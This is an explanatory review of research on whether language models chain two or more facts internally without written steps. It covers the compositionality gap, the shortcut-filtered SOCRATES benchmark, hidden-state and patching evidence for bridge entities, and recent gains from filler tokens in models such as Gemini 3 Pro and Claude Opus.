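# Latent multi-hop reasoning in language models: failed two-hop questions and internal evidence of intermediate steps

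## What a two-hop question asks of a language model

Answering a two-hop question requires chaining two facts, the first of which supplies an entity that the question does not name. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a person recalls that John Lennon performed the song and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. A language model, a program that continues text one small piece at a time, may correctly complete both "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" but still fail on the combined question when it must answer immediately. Researchers have measured these failures with the compositionality gap, the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose individual facts it gets right. They have also looked inside models for the intermediate entity, in this case John Lennon. They often find it, sometimes even when the model's answer is wrong,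 and it is unclear what this implies about the model's ability to reason.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) ask a language model to finish the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first hop follows the relation "performer" from the named entity, *Imagine*, to John Lennon, who is the bridge entity. The second hop follows the relation "spouse" from Lennon to the answer, Yoko Ono. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) write this structure as a nested function, $r_2(r_1(e_1))$, where $e_1$ is *Imagine*, $r_1$ returns the performer of a song, and $r_2$ takes that performer as input and returns their spouse.

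Both facts in this example sit in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A two-hop question can also supply its facts in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, told models in which year each of three people was born (Ann in 1987, say) and added three sentences of the type "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". To give Bob's birth year, the models only had to join two sentences from the prompt, without recalling anything from training. None of the models, which had up to 8 billion parameters and had not been fine-tuned, reliably beat random guessing, which is right a third of the time. The largest transformers were right about 50% of the time when the prompt contained only these sentences, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. So models can fail to join two facts even when they don't have to recall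 them. Most research on two-hop questions concerns the case that looks harder, in which the model must both find the two facts in its parameters and join them.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The models in this research are nearly all transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer makes the new hidden state by adding two things to the old one, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write as

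$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a_i^{\ell}$ and $m_i^{\ell}$ are the contributions of the layer's attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayers.

Attention moves information between positions. At the final "is" of the example, it can bring in information from the hidden states at "Imagine" or "spouse". A position cannot receive information from later positions, so "Imagine" can draw on "The spouse of the performer of" but not on the "is" that follows. The MLP sublayer processes each position separately. Researchers commonly treat it as a store of associations that takes in a hidden state representing an entity and outputs information about that entity. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

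A forward pass is one trip through the model's stack of layers, and it uses the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one. Among the models that Biran and colleagues studied, those with around 7 billion parameters have 32 layers, and those with 70 billion have 80.

### How a model recalls a single fact

Geva and colleagues traced single-fact recall in two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), using about 1,200 prompts for each, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. They describe recall in three steps.

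In the early layers, the hidden state at the subject's last token accumulates attributes of the subject. When researchers converted GPT-2's hidden state for "Iron Man" into its most probable words, the list included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". If the subject comes first in the sentence, these attributes cannot depend on the words that follow, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, the model collects facts about Beats Music before it processes "is owned by". Early MLP sublayers add most of these attributes. Cancelling them cut the share of subject-related words in the hidden state by about 88%, while cancelling attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%.

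Next, the relation passes to the final token, and attention uses it to extract the one requested attribute from the subject's hidden state. The researchers saw this order when they blocked the final token from attending to other positions over a window of layers. Blocking the relation hurts the prediction in earlier layers, while blocking the subject hurts it in the middle and upper layers, where the probability of the right answer falls by up to 60%. The extraction is selective, since on average the right attribute ranked only about 1,000th among the words readable from the subject's hidden state but first in what attention delivered to the final token. Geva and colleagues observed such extraction by attention in about 68% of GPT-2's predictions.

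Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the usual pattern in GPT and Llama models, where MLP sublayers contribute more to recall than attention sublayers. In models built on Qwen, however, the earliest attention sublayers contributed more. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's hidden state at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, fed the frozen copy to every later layer, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model could still produce the answer. On average that was between layers 4 and 5 of 32 in Llama and around layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Recall usually needed several layers in sequence rather than a single layer. For about 80% of facts they also found an alternative route, which finished on average near layer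 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. They call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading", though they leave open whether the models use the deeper routes in an undisturbed run.

### Two recalls in one pass

At the token "Imagine" in the two-hop prompt, the early layers gather attributes of the song. Because the words "performer of" come earlier in the sentence, the hidden state at this position can already represent John Lennon. Suppose it does so by layer 10 of 32. For the second hop, the model needs Lennon's attributes, in particular his spouse. If the prompt were "The spouse of John Lennon is", his name would be in the input and the early layers would collect those attributes in the usual way. In the two-hop prompt, Lennon is not represented until layer 10, after the layers that normally collect attributes have processed this position. The model has to do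 the second recall in the remaining 22 layers, either at "Imagine" or at the final token after attention has carried the bridge entity there.

Biran and colleagues hypothesize that a model answers a two-hop question by running the same kind of fact extraction twice. They point out that the second extraction may then happen in layers that don't contain the second fact. For example, a model could store "Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono" in early layers, where a one-hop question can retrieve it, but have no usable copy in the later layers where the two-hop question requires it. This is less certain given the deeper routes that Hochman and colleagues found, which suggest that later layers can often recover a fact too. But those experiments started each route from the subject's own tokens, so the results may not apply to an entity that the model has derived partway through its layers.

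None of this makes a two-hop question impossible in principle. The known theoretical limits concern tasks whose number of steps grows with the input. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, explain that a transformer's depth bounds how many serial computations it can perform before answering, and that writing $T$ intermediate steps raises the bound to $T$. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove related limits and test them on problems such as multiplying a long sequence of finite group elements, where each product depends on the one before. A two-hop question needs two recalls, however long it is. Thirty-two layers could be enough, but only experiments can show whether training produces a model that uses them for both recalls.

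Writing down the bridge entity removes the difficulty. If the model first produces "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name becomes part of its input. The new tokens have their own positions and start at the first layer, so the early layers gather Lennon's attributes as they would for the single-hop question. The second hop is then ordinary recall. More generally, He and colleagues argue that information can travel at most as many steps as there are layers, and that the only way to get more steps is to produce a token and feed it back in.

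Intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer form a chain of thought. In latent reasoning, the model carries out intermediate steps inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, informally describe this as reasoning that the model does "in its head". *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) uses the term more widely, for a family of methods that compute with hidden states in place of written steps. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) studies models trained to feed a hidden state back in as the next input several times before they answer, which gives them extra passes through their layers without writing any words. The puzzle about *Imagine* concerns ordinary models, which have to reach the answer's first token in a single pass.

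### Three readings of success and failure

A model may complete both single-fact prompts correctly but get the combined question wrong. One explanation, the no-composition reading, is that the model never combines the two facts and instead recalls an answer or guesses. Training may link *Imagine* directly to Yoko Ono because many texts mention them together. Where no such link exists, guessing a famous name will sometimes give the right answer. Both routes are shortcuts because they skip the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues expect a real model to mix several routes, from shallow matching of words that occur together to actual multi-hop reasoning.

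On the limited-execution reading, the model can compose in general but fails when it can't carry the computation through. For example, the bridge entity may form too late or reach layers that lack the second fact. Biran and colleagues suggest a limit of this kind when they write that a model may "run out" of layers.

The fact-dependent reading is that the model composes only some facts, depending on how it learned them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on invented facts. Its lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly, but its upper layers could use it only when the second fact had also appeared inside two-hop examples during training. In the much larger Llama 2 models, Yang and colleagues found that the use of a latent pathway also varied strongly with the type of question.

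The readings lead to different expectations about what a model gets right, what its hidden states contain, and what happens under patching. Patching means replacing a hidden state, or part of one, with another and observing how the output changes.

| Reading | Behaviour | Hidden states | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No composition | Success depends on how strongly the named entity suggests the answer, or on how popular the answer is. It collapses when neither helps. | The bridge entity may be present, but its presence makes no difference to success. | Swapping Lennon for another singer leaves the answer as it was. |
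| Limited execution | Success extends to many kinds of facts, including ones with no shortcut. Failures are scattered among them. | Failures often contain the bridge entity, but later or more weakly than successes do. | A swap yields the other singer's spouse. Supplying the bridge entity earlier repairs many failures. |
| Fact-dependent composition | Success divides sharply by type of fact or by how the model learned it, even when single-fact accuracy is equal. | The bridge entity can be equally clear on both sides of the divide. | Swaps work for facts that the model can compose and fail for the rest. |

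Some observations are consistent with all three readings in the table. John Lennon could be found in the hidden state at "Imagine" under any of them, because ordinary recall gathers a song's attributes there and the performer is an obvious candidate. Chain of thought could also succeed under any of them, because writing the bridge entity turns the question into two single recalls that the model can manage.

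Swapping the bridge entity separates these explanations better. Lindsey and colleagues explain the test using the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". If the answer depends on an intermediate representation of Texas, replacing it with that of another state should make the model give that state's capital. If the model uses a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin, the swap would not change the answer. When the model already answers correctly, this test cannot distinguish limited execution from fact-dependent composition, because the swap should work under both. The two explanations make different predictions about the questions the model fails. If it fails because the bridge entity forms too late, the same fact should work as a second hop in one question and fail in another, depending on when the bridge entity forms. If it fails because of how it learned the fact, an early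 bridge entity should not help. This distinction is not always clear, since a fact that training has left only in the early layers would produce both patterns.

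## The compositionality gap and the problem of shortcuts

Press, Zhang and colleagues named the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, released in 2022 and published in 2023. They measured the gap in GPT-3, a family of OpenAI language models of several sizes. One of their test sets, Compositional Celebrities, contains 8,693 two-hop questions about famous people. Fourteen of its 17 categories use a celebrity's country of birth as the bridge entity and ask for a fact about that country, such as its capital, currency, telephone code or name in Japanese. The other three use the year of birth and ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year, who won the Masters golf tournament or who was president of the United States. Press and colleagues tried to combine facts in ways that were unlikely to appear in training text, but the bridge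 entities repeat often. In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) reused 6,547 of the birthplace questions and list only 117 countries among the intermediate answers.

Written as a formula, the gap is a conditional proportion:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{both single facts right, two-hop answer wrong}}{\text{both single facts right}}$$

Suppose a small model answers eight questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" The results below are invented for this example.

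| Landmark | Country of the landmark | Capital of that country | Two-hop answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | right | right | right |
| Machu Picchu | right | right | right |
| Petra | right | right | wrong |
| Angkor Wat | right | right | wrong |
| Kilimanjaro | right | wrong | wrong |
| Uluru | right | wrong | wrong |
| Borobudur | wrong | right | right |
| Lalibela | wrong | wrong | wrong |

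The model answers both single-hop questions correctly for the first four landmarks but gets the two-hop question wrong for two of them, so its gap is 2/4, or 50%. The other four rows don't count, even Borobudur, where the model places the temple in the wrong country but still names the right capital.

If a larger model knew all 16 single facts and answered four of the eight two-hop questions, single-fact accuracy would rise from 11/16 to 16/16 and two-hop accuracy from 3/8 to 4/8, but the gap would be 4/8, which is still 50%. Press and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), larger GPT-3 models improved faster on single-hop questions than on multi-hop ones, and the gap did not shrink. The survey concludes that the ability to reason does not depend on model size, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one family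 of models.

In two newer model families, however, the gap shrank as models grew. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks, one of which was to give the birth year of a book's author from the book's title. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, and in the OLMo 2 family from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. The improvement slowed with size, and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one.

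Press and colleagues also proposed self-ask, a method for narrowing the gap. The model writes a follow-up question, such as where the celebrity was born, answers it, and uses the answer to write the next one. A search engine can answer the follow-up questions instead. Self-ask scored a few percentage points higher than ordinary chain of thought on three benchmarks of multi-hop questions. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) reports a similar benefit from written steps on HotpotQA, another set of multi-hop questions. GPT-3 answered the sub-questions more accurately than the whole questions, chain of thought raised its accuracy on the whole questions, and sub-questions written by people helped further. These results show that much of the required knowledge was available to GPT-3, but not why it failed to use that knowledge in a single pass.

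### How the raw gap misleads

In the invented table, the model may have used a shortcut from the Eiffel Tower directly to Paris. If so, the question doesn't test composition, and dropping it raises the compositionality gap from 2/4 to 2/3.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) calls a direct link from the named entity to the answer a subject-object shortcut. In the paper's example, a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model could easily associate the answer, the United States, with an American actor without working out that the year was 1984. A relation-object shortcut is a popular guess prompted by the question's wording, such as completing "the country of" with "United States".

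They then checked Compositional Celebrities for subject-object shortcuts by searching Dolma v1.5, a public collection of over four billion training documents. For 7,415 of the 8,693 questions, or 85%, at least one document contained both the celebrity and the answer. This was true of every question about a capital, latitude or longitude, but of only 21% of those asking for a country's name in Urdu. A shared document makes a shortcut possible but doesn't prove that a model uses one, and a single document among billions may not affect the model. A right answer is therefore hard to interpret on 85% of the questions, but the share of right answers that came from shortcuts could be much lower.

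Researchers can just as easily err in the other direction. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) warn against "spurious failures" as well as "spurious successes". Their warning concerns artificial training set-ups, but ordinary question answering produces spurious failures too.

The wording of a question can change the measured gap. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote 20 two-hop chains and tested them on three small models in two phrasings. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 single-fact questions correctly, but only 12 of the two-hop questions in one phrasing and 14 in the other, so its gap was either 40% or 30%. With only 20 chains, two answers change the gap by ten points, but researchers who use only one phrasing can't tell how much of the gap comes from the phrasing.

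The compositionality gap also depends on the format of the prompt. In their main experiment, Khandelwal and Pavlick showed the model ten solved examples and a new input without stating the task. For the rule "add 100, then double", a model would see pairs such as 922 and 2044 and have to infer the rule. When the researchers added a short instruction, the gap fell more steeply with model size, and the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters came much closer to closing it. Some of the original failures therefore probably occurred because the model had not identified the task.

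Scoring also introduces errors. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 251 cases in which models were marked as failing a combined question despite knowing its parts. In 70 of them (28%), the reasoning was substantially correct and the fault lay in the scoring or the answer format.

A model may give the right date for the invention of the telephone when asked one way and a wrong date when asked another. If researchers use only the first phrasing, they record the fact as known, and a later failure on the combined question looks like a failure to compose. In the same study, Yu and colleagues required models to answer consistently across several paraphrases of each fact. This removed 15–44% of the cases that would have passed the usual single check and lowered the overall failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. In the invented table, if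 the model could place Petra in Jordan in only one of four phrasings, Petra would be excluded and the gap would fall from 2/4 to 1/3.

Unstable knowledge did not explain all the failures. On the simplest questions, about which of two events came first, DeepHermes-3 still failed in 47% of cases after the stricter check and Qwen3-8B in none, although their knowledge of the single facts was almost equally stable. There were only 19 and 17 such cases, respectively. The sizes of these corrections may not carry over to two-hop questions that a model must answer immediately, because these models could write up to four sentences of reasoning and comparing two dates involves no bridge entity.

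### How SOCRATES excludes shortcuts

To measure latent reasoning without shortcuts, Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES ("shortcut-free latent reasoning"). Each of its 7,232 test cases pairs a two-hop question with its two single-hop questions. The test cases cover 17 combinations of a first and second relation, called relation compositions, such as a person's year of birth followed by that year's Nobel laureate in chemistry. The bridge entity is always a country, city, university or year.

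The researchers searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for pairs of facts that are each well known but that few texts would combine. They left out relations that change over time, such as marriage, which rules out the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". They also left out combinations that people often mention together, such as a novel's main character and that character's creator. Further rules applied to individual questions. For example, if a question asks which country hosted an event in a person's year of birth, the host must not be the person's own country, which rules out the question about Scarlett Johansson.

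Some names make the bridge entity easy to guess. For example, the name "University of Washington" suggests that the university is in the United States. The researchers therefore asked two inexpensive models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess the country from the name of each university or person, and discarded the question if either guessed correctly. The fact that Natalie Portman was born in Israel passed this filter.

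The next filter cut the roughly 100,000 remaining candidates to about 32,000. Ideally the researchers would have searched each model's training data for texts containing both the named entity and the answer. Most developers don't release that data, so the researchers instead searched six public training collections with a total of about 4.8 billion distinct documents. They dropped a question if any known name of the named entity appeared in the same document as any known name of the answer. Nearly all the questions left had a year as the bridge entity, and the researchers thinned out these year questions to reach the final 7,232.

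Removing co-occurrences does not prevent a model from guessing a popular answer, and these guesses vary from model to model. Yang and colleagues therefore used a method from Biran and colleagues during testing. They replaced the specific person in the question with "the person", or removed the first hop, and asked again. If the model still gave the right answer, they excluded the question for that model. One example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Turid Balke was born. The answer, for 1921, is Albert Einstein, a natural guess for any question about that prize.

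The researchers also had to stop the models from writing out the intermediate step. The prompt told instruction-tuned models to fill in a blank and not to explain the answer. Some still wrote the bridge entity first, and others listed several options that included the right one. The researchers excluded correct answers of both types.

Their measure, latent composability, covers only the questions left after these exclusions. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly among those for which it gets both single facts right. This is the complement of the compositionality gap, so a composability of 8% means a gap of 92%.

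### What the SOCRATES results show

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from nine families. The two best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were among the leading models of 2024.

| Bridge entity | Relation compositions | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 5 | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 9 | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| University | 2 | 58 | too few for a firm figure | too few for a firm figure |
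| City | 1 | 33 | too few for a firm figure | too few for a firm figure |
| All | 17 | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall figures are a poor measure of these models' two-hop success in general, because years are the bridge entity in 96% of the questions. The co-occurrence filter removed most questions with other bridge entities. With equal numbers of country and year questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored about 45%. The success rate depends on what the questions are about, so neither this score nor the overall one is the model's "true" rate.

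The difference between questions that connect two facts through a country and those that connect them through a year is more informative. In one published example, a model correctly named "Nokor Reach" as the national anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is located, Cambodia. In another, a model failed to name Dublin as the host of the Eurovision Song Contest in 1995, the year Chalita Suansane was born. In each case, the model knew both single facts. A success rate above 80% on questions like the first is hard to reconcile with the reading that models do not compose facts, at least when the facts connect through a country.

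To check whether the country questions contained shortcuts that the filters missed, the researchers removed every country question whose named entity and answer appeared together in a Google search. Only five models had enough questions left to measure, and their composability fell by an average of just 3% relative to its previous value. The filter for revealing names is weaker because the tested models were more capable than the two that did the guessing. Revealing names make the first hop easier, but a model that infers "Cambodia" from a university's name must still complete the second hop, from Cambodia to its anthem.

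The filters had a large effect on the measured rate. Yang and colleagues also built a dataset with almost the same mix of relation compositions but without the precautions against shortcuts, and they scored it without excluding guesses. Average composability was about three times as high on this dataset. Some of that difference may come from the choice of entities. A person whose name never appears in the same document as the answer, across 4.8 billion documents, is probably more obscure than the average celebrity, and facts about obscure people may be harder for models to use.

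Chain of thought nearly closed the gap for GPT-4o, which answered 92.8% of the two-hop questions correctly when it could write its steps and 7.6% when it could not. Its success also varied much less with the type of bridge entity. It answered hardly any questions correctly without chain of thought but incorrectly with it. These results limit how much of the gap unstable knowledge can explain, because if GPT-4o had often failed to recall the single facts, it should have failed more questions when it wrote out its steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's few failures with chain of thought do suggest some instability, since in 96% of them it wrote the wrong bridge entity after giving the right one in answer to the single-hop question. Telling Claude to think step by step "only internally" did not help, and its composability in that test was 6.1%.

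Scale made little difference to latent composability. To compare models of different sizes, the researchers used only questions for which every model got both facts right. GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Chain-of-thought success increased much more with size. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a larger effect of scale in Llama 3, but they compared models that differed in size by a factor of 400 and did not filter out co-occurrences. Larger models may memorise more direct links, which would narrow the gap measured without this filter even if composition had not improved.

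The clearest successes come from a much weaker model, OLMo 7B. Its developers released all of its training text in order, along with hundreds of copies of the model saved during training. Yang and colleagues could therefore confirm that the named entity and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence, rather than estimate this from other text collections. They found 110 questions for which OLMo knew both single facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and for 12 of those it began to do so only after learning both facts. We would expect this order if the model was combining the facts. The numbers are small, but they are evidence that ordinary pretraining can produce some latent two-hop reasoning.

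It is still unclear why models do so much better when the bridge entity is a country than when it is a year. Yang and colleagues speculate that training text more often presents facts about countries together, which would give models practice at composing them. This would fit the fact-dependent reading. They also copied hidden states from two-hop questions in Mistral 7B into a separate prompt and let the model continue. It produced the bridge entity more often when that entity was a country than when it was a year. This suggests that some year questions already fail at the first hop, which fits the limited-execution reading better, because fact-dependent composition could fail even when the model represents the bridge entity clearly.

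### What answers alone leave open

A filtered test like SOCRATES can show how often a model correctly answers a given type of question once its designers have removed the shortcuts they know about. The model could still be using a shortcut they missed, so the strength of the evidence for composition depends on how complete their list is. Balesni and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on invented facts permits a stricter test, because no earlier text can link the named entity to the answer.

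Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. In Yavuz's test, models that erred typically gave the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. A model that does this has apparently completed only the first hop. If it answers "Oslo" instead, it may never have reached Denmark, or it may have reached Denmark and then retrieved the wrong capital. The compositionality gap does not distinguish between these failures.

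Correct answers can also come from different internal processes. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the hidden states of a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. They could read off the intermediate word when the model correctly found a word's opposite and translated it into Spanish, but when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no readable trace of the director.

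## Recent models answering without written steps

The best models in the SOCRATES test, which date from 2024, correctly answered fewer than 7% of the questions that connect two known facts through a year. Around the start of 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models on similar questions that connect facts through a number, and they did much better. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps.

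### Questions chained through numbers

Each of Greenblatt's questions starts from a fact whose value is a whole number, such as the atomic number of an element, the age at which a famous person died, or the number of representatives that a US state sends to the House. That number then identifies a state by the order in which it joined the union, another element by its atomic number, or an award by its year, counted from 1900. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium's atomic number is 37, so the year is 1937 and the answer is Roger Martin du Gard. The model also has to do a small addition, which is not counted as a hop.

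A third hop leads from a state to its flower, motto or number of counties, or from an award winner to a date of birth. For example, Alexander Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and Nebraska's state flower is the goldenrod. Some chains end in another number, which can start another hop.

Few texts probably mention rubidium and Martin du Gard together, so a memorised link is unlikely. Greenblatt relied on combining unrelated facts like these to prevent shortcuts, whereas Yang and colleagues also searched billions of documents for shortcuts. To limit lucky guesses, Greenblatt chose types of question for which always guessing the most common final or intermediate answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt also avoided steps that a model could read as a name. For example, "17th US president" is such a common way to introduce Andrew Johnson that a question about that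 president's birthday would be close to a single-hop question.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so nearly all its failures without written steps count towards the compositionality gap.

To prevent written steps, Greenblatt reused a set-up from an earlier study of mathematics problems, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025). The prompt contained solved examples and an instruction to answer immediately. With Claude models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:" and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. Only the bare answer counted as correct, so a reply that began with the bridge entity was marked wrong.

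Users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt tried to prevent it by prefilling the model's replies through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Greenblatt also showed the model 20 solved examples and marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The scores would be too high if Gemini sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter failed to return the text, but Greenblatt put the chance of a significant overestimate at a bit under 10%. Gemini did no better than chance on tasks that are very hard without written steps but should have been easy with hidden reasoning. Greenblatt also capped replies at 20 tokens, and raising the cap changed little.

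### How far the models get

Greenblatt ran the test with and without filler tokens, which have no useful content and are placed between the question and the answer. The filler was a count from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

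GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. On four hops, every model was at or near chance.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores on two-hop and three-hop questions, and Opus 4's on two-hop questions, are so far above the 5% guessing rate that they are hard to explain without composition. Opus 4's 7% on three-hop questions is too close to the guessing rate to show much.

Gemini's accuracy with filler falls from 60% on two-hop questions to 34% on three-hop questions, a factor of about 0.57. If a fourth hop reduced accuracy by the same factor, Gemini would still answer about 19% of four-hop questions correctly, but its accuracy drops to near chance. This looks more like the model running out of layers than like the added chance of error from one more hop. However, the four-hop questions are also more convoluted, and the model may parse them badly.

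The errors follow no obvious pattern. Gemini correctly gave the motto of the state whose order of admission to the Union matches the atomic number of selenium (34), but got the same question wrong for rhodium (45). Greenblatt compared ten three-hop successes with ten failures and saw no strong pattern, though some types of question are probably easier. The limited-execution reading predicts such scattered failures.

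Scores also depend heavily on the choice of facts. On two-hop questions about facts that Greenblatt expected to be more prominent, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively attributes the fall to Gemini being unusually good at recalling award winners, which this set left out. Opus 4 may have improved because it combines only certain facts, or because it recalls prominent facts in earlier layers and so has more layers left for the second hop. With so few types of question, neither model's score is a general rate of two-hop success.

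Newer models also don't always do better. Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5 on this test, even though Opus 4.5 is better at mathematics without written steps (45% against 37% on easy competition problems). Opus 4.5 did well on the single facts, so missing knowledge can't be the reason. Opus 4.5 is cheaper to use and may be smaller, but Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models.

Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 the facts in the prompt, in tables listing every possible answer for each hop. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model correctly answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions. By contrast, Allen-Zhu's models of up to 8 billion parameters could barely join two facts from a prompt. Opus 4.5 can follow the chain when each hop only requires matching an entry in a table, so its difficulty with the original questions lies in recalling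 facts from its parameters partway through.

### Why text without content helps

In 2023, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reported that filler did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) warned against extending such results to larger models, since those results did not show whether transformers in general were unable to use filler. Greenblatt later found the first measurable benefit in Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, so the effect existed for well over a year before Greenblatt's study described it.

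Repeating the question has a similar effect. Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems rose from 45% to 51% with either a count to 300 or five copies of the problem. Repeats were more reliable for weaker models. Rows of dots and "lorem ipsum" (dummy Latin text) worked about as well as counting, but very long filler often hurt performance. Opus 4 scored 37% without filler, 44% with a count to 300, and 41% with a count to 3,000.

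Greenblatt tested whether filler works only as a cue for the model to try harder by changing how the prompt described it. The description made almost no difference. Opus 4.5 scored 51.1% when the prompt described the filler numbers as extra space to process the problem, 50.4% when it didn't mention them, and 51.1% when it described them as "distractor tokens".

A better explanation is that filler lets the model do more computation in parallel. The hidden states at the filler positions can draw on the question, and the position that produces the answer can draw on them. The number of layers still limits the longest possible chain of steps, because filler, unlike a written bridge entity, does not feed an intermediate result back into the model. With 300 extra positions, the model could look up rubidium's atomic number at several of them and pass on the clearest result, or keep the number at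 one position while it works on the year at another.

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the effect of filler on two large models with public parameters, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task used two-hop spelling questions, such as "What is the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana?" Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on this task from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. Filler placed before the question did not help. This fits the explanation that filler gives the model more room to compute, because positions before the question cannot use information from it.

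They then looked inside the models on questions such as "the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon". The position that produces the answer drew directly on the question when there was no filler. Adding filler made it draw much less on the question and more on the filler positions, which themselves drew on the question. The researchers converted hidden states into their most probable words and could read the first number at early filler positions and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled both facts but failed to combine them.

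Brauer and colleagues used patching to test whether the answer depends on this material. In 500 pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, they replaced what the model had stored at the filler positions for one question with what it had stored for the other. The other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions, but it became the output in only 13% of cases, so the model doesn't rely on the filler positions alone. On another task, solving a chain of equations, the intermediate values appeared across the filler in the same order of layers as in an ordinary single pass. The computation looked much more like that pass spread over more positions than like a written derivation.

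These gains count against the no-composition reading. Counting to 300 supplies no facts, yet it nearly doubles Opus 4's success on two hops and Gemini 3 Pro's on three. The fact-dependent reading doesn't predict this improvement either, because the model's training is the same with and without filler. But some of the gain could come from easier recall of each fact, since DeepSeek rose from 54% to about 72% on questions that only add a given number to one recalled fact. The effect also varies between tasks. On generated arithmetic problems, repeats raised Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 68%, while a count to 100 lowered it to 32%. The workaround that stops Gemini from reasoning may be partly responsible.

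### Adding facts and chaining them

In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without chain of thought. To make the prediction testable, Gao asked on the prediction market Manifold whether a model would be able by 2026 to add the atomic number of uranium to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the correct answer, 168 (92 + 76), in all 128 of Greenblatt's attempts.

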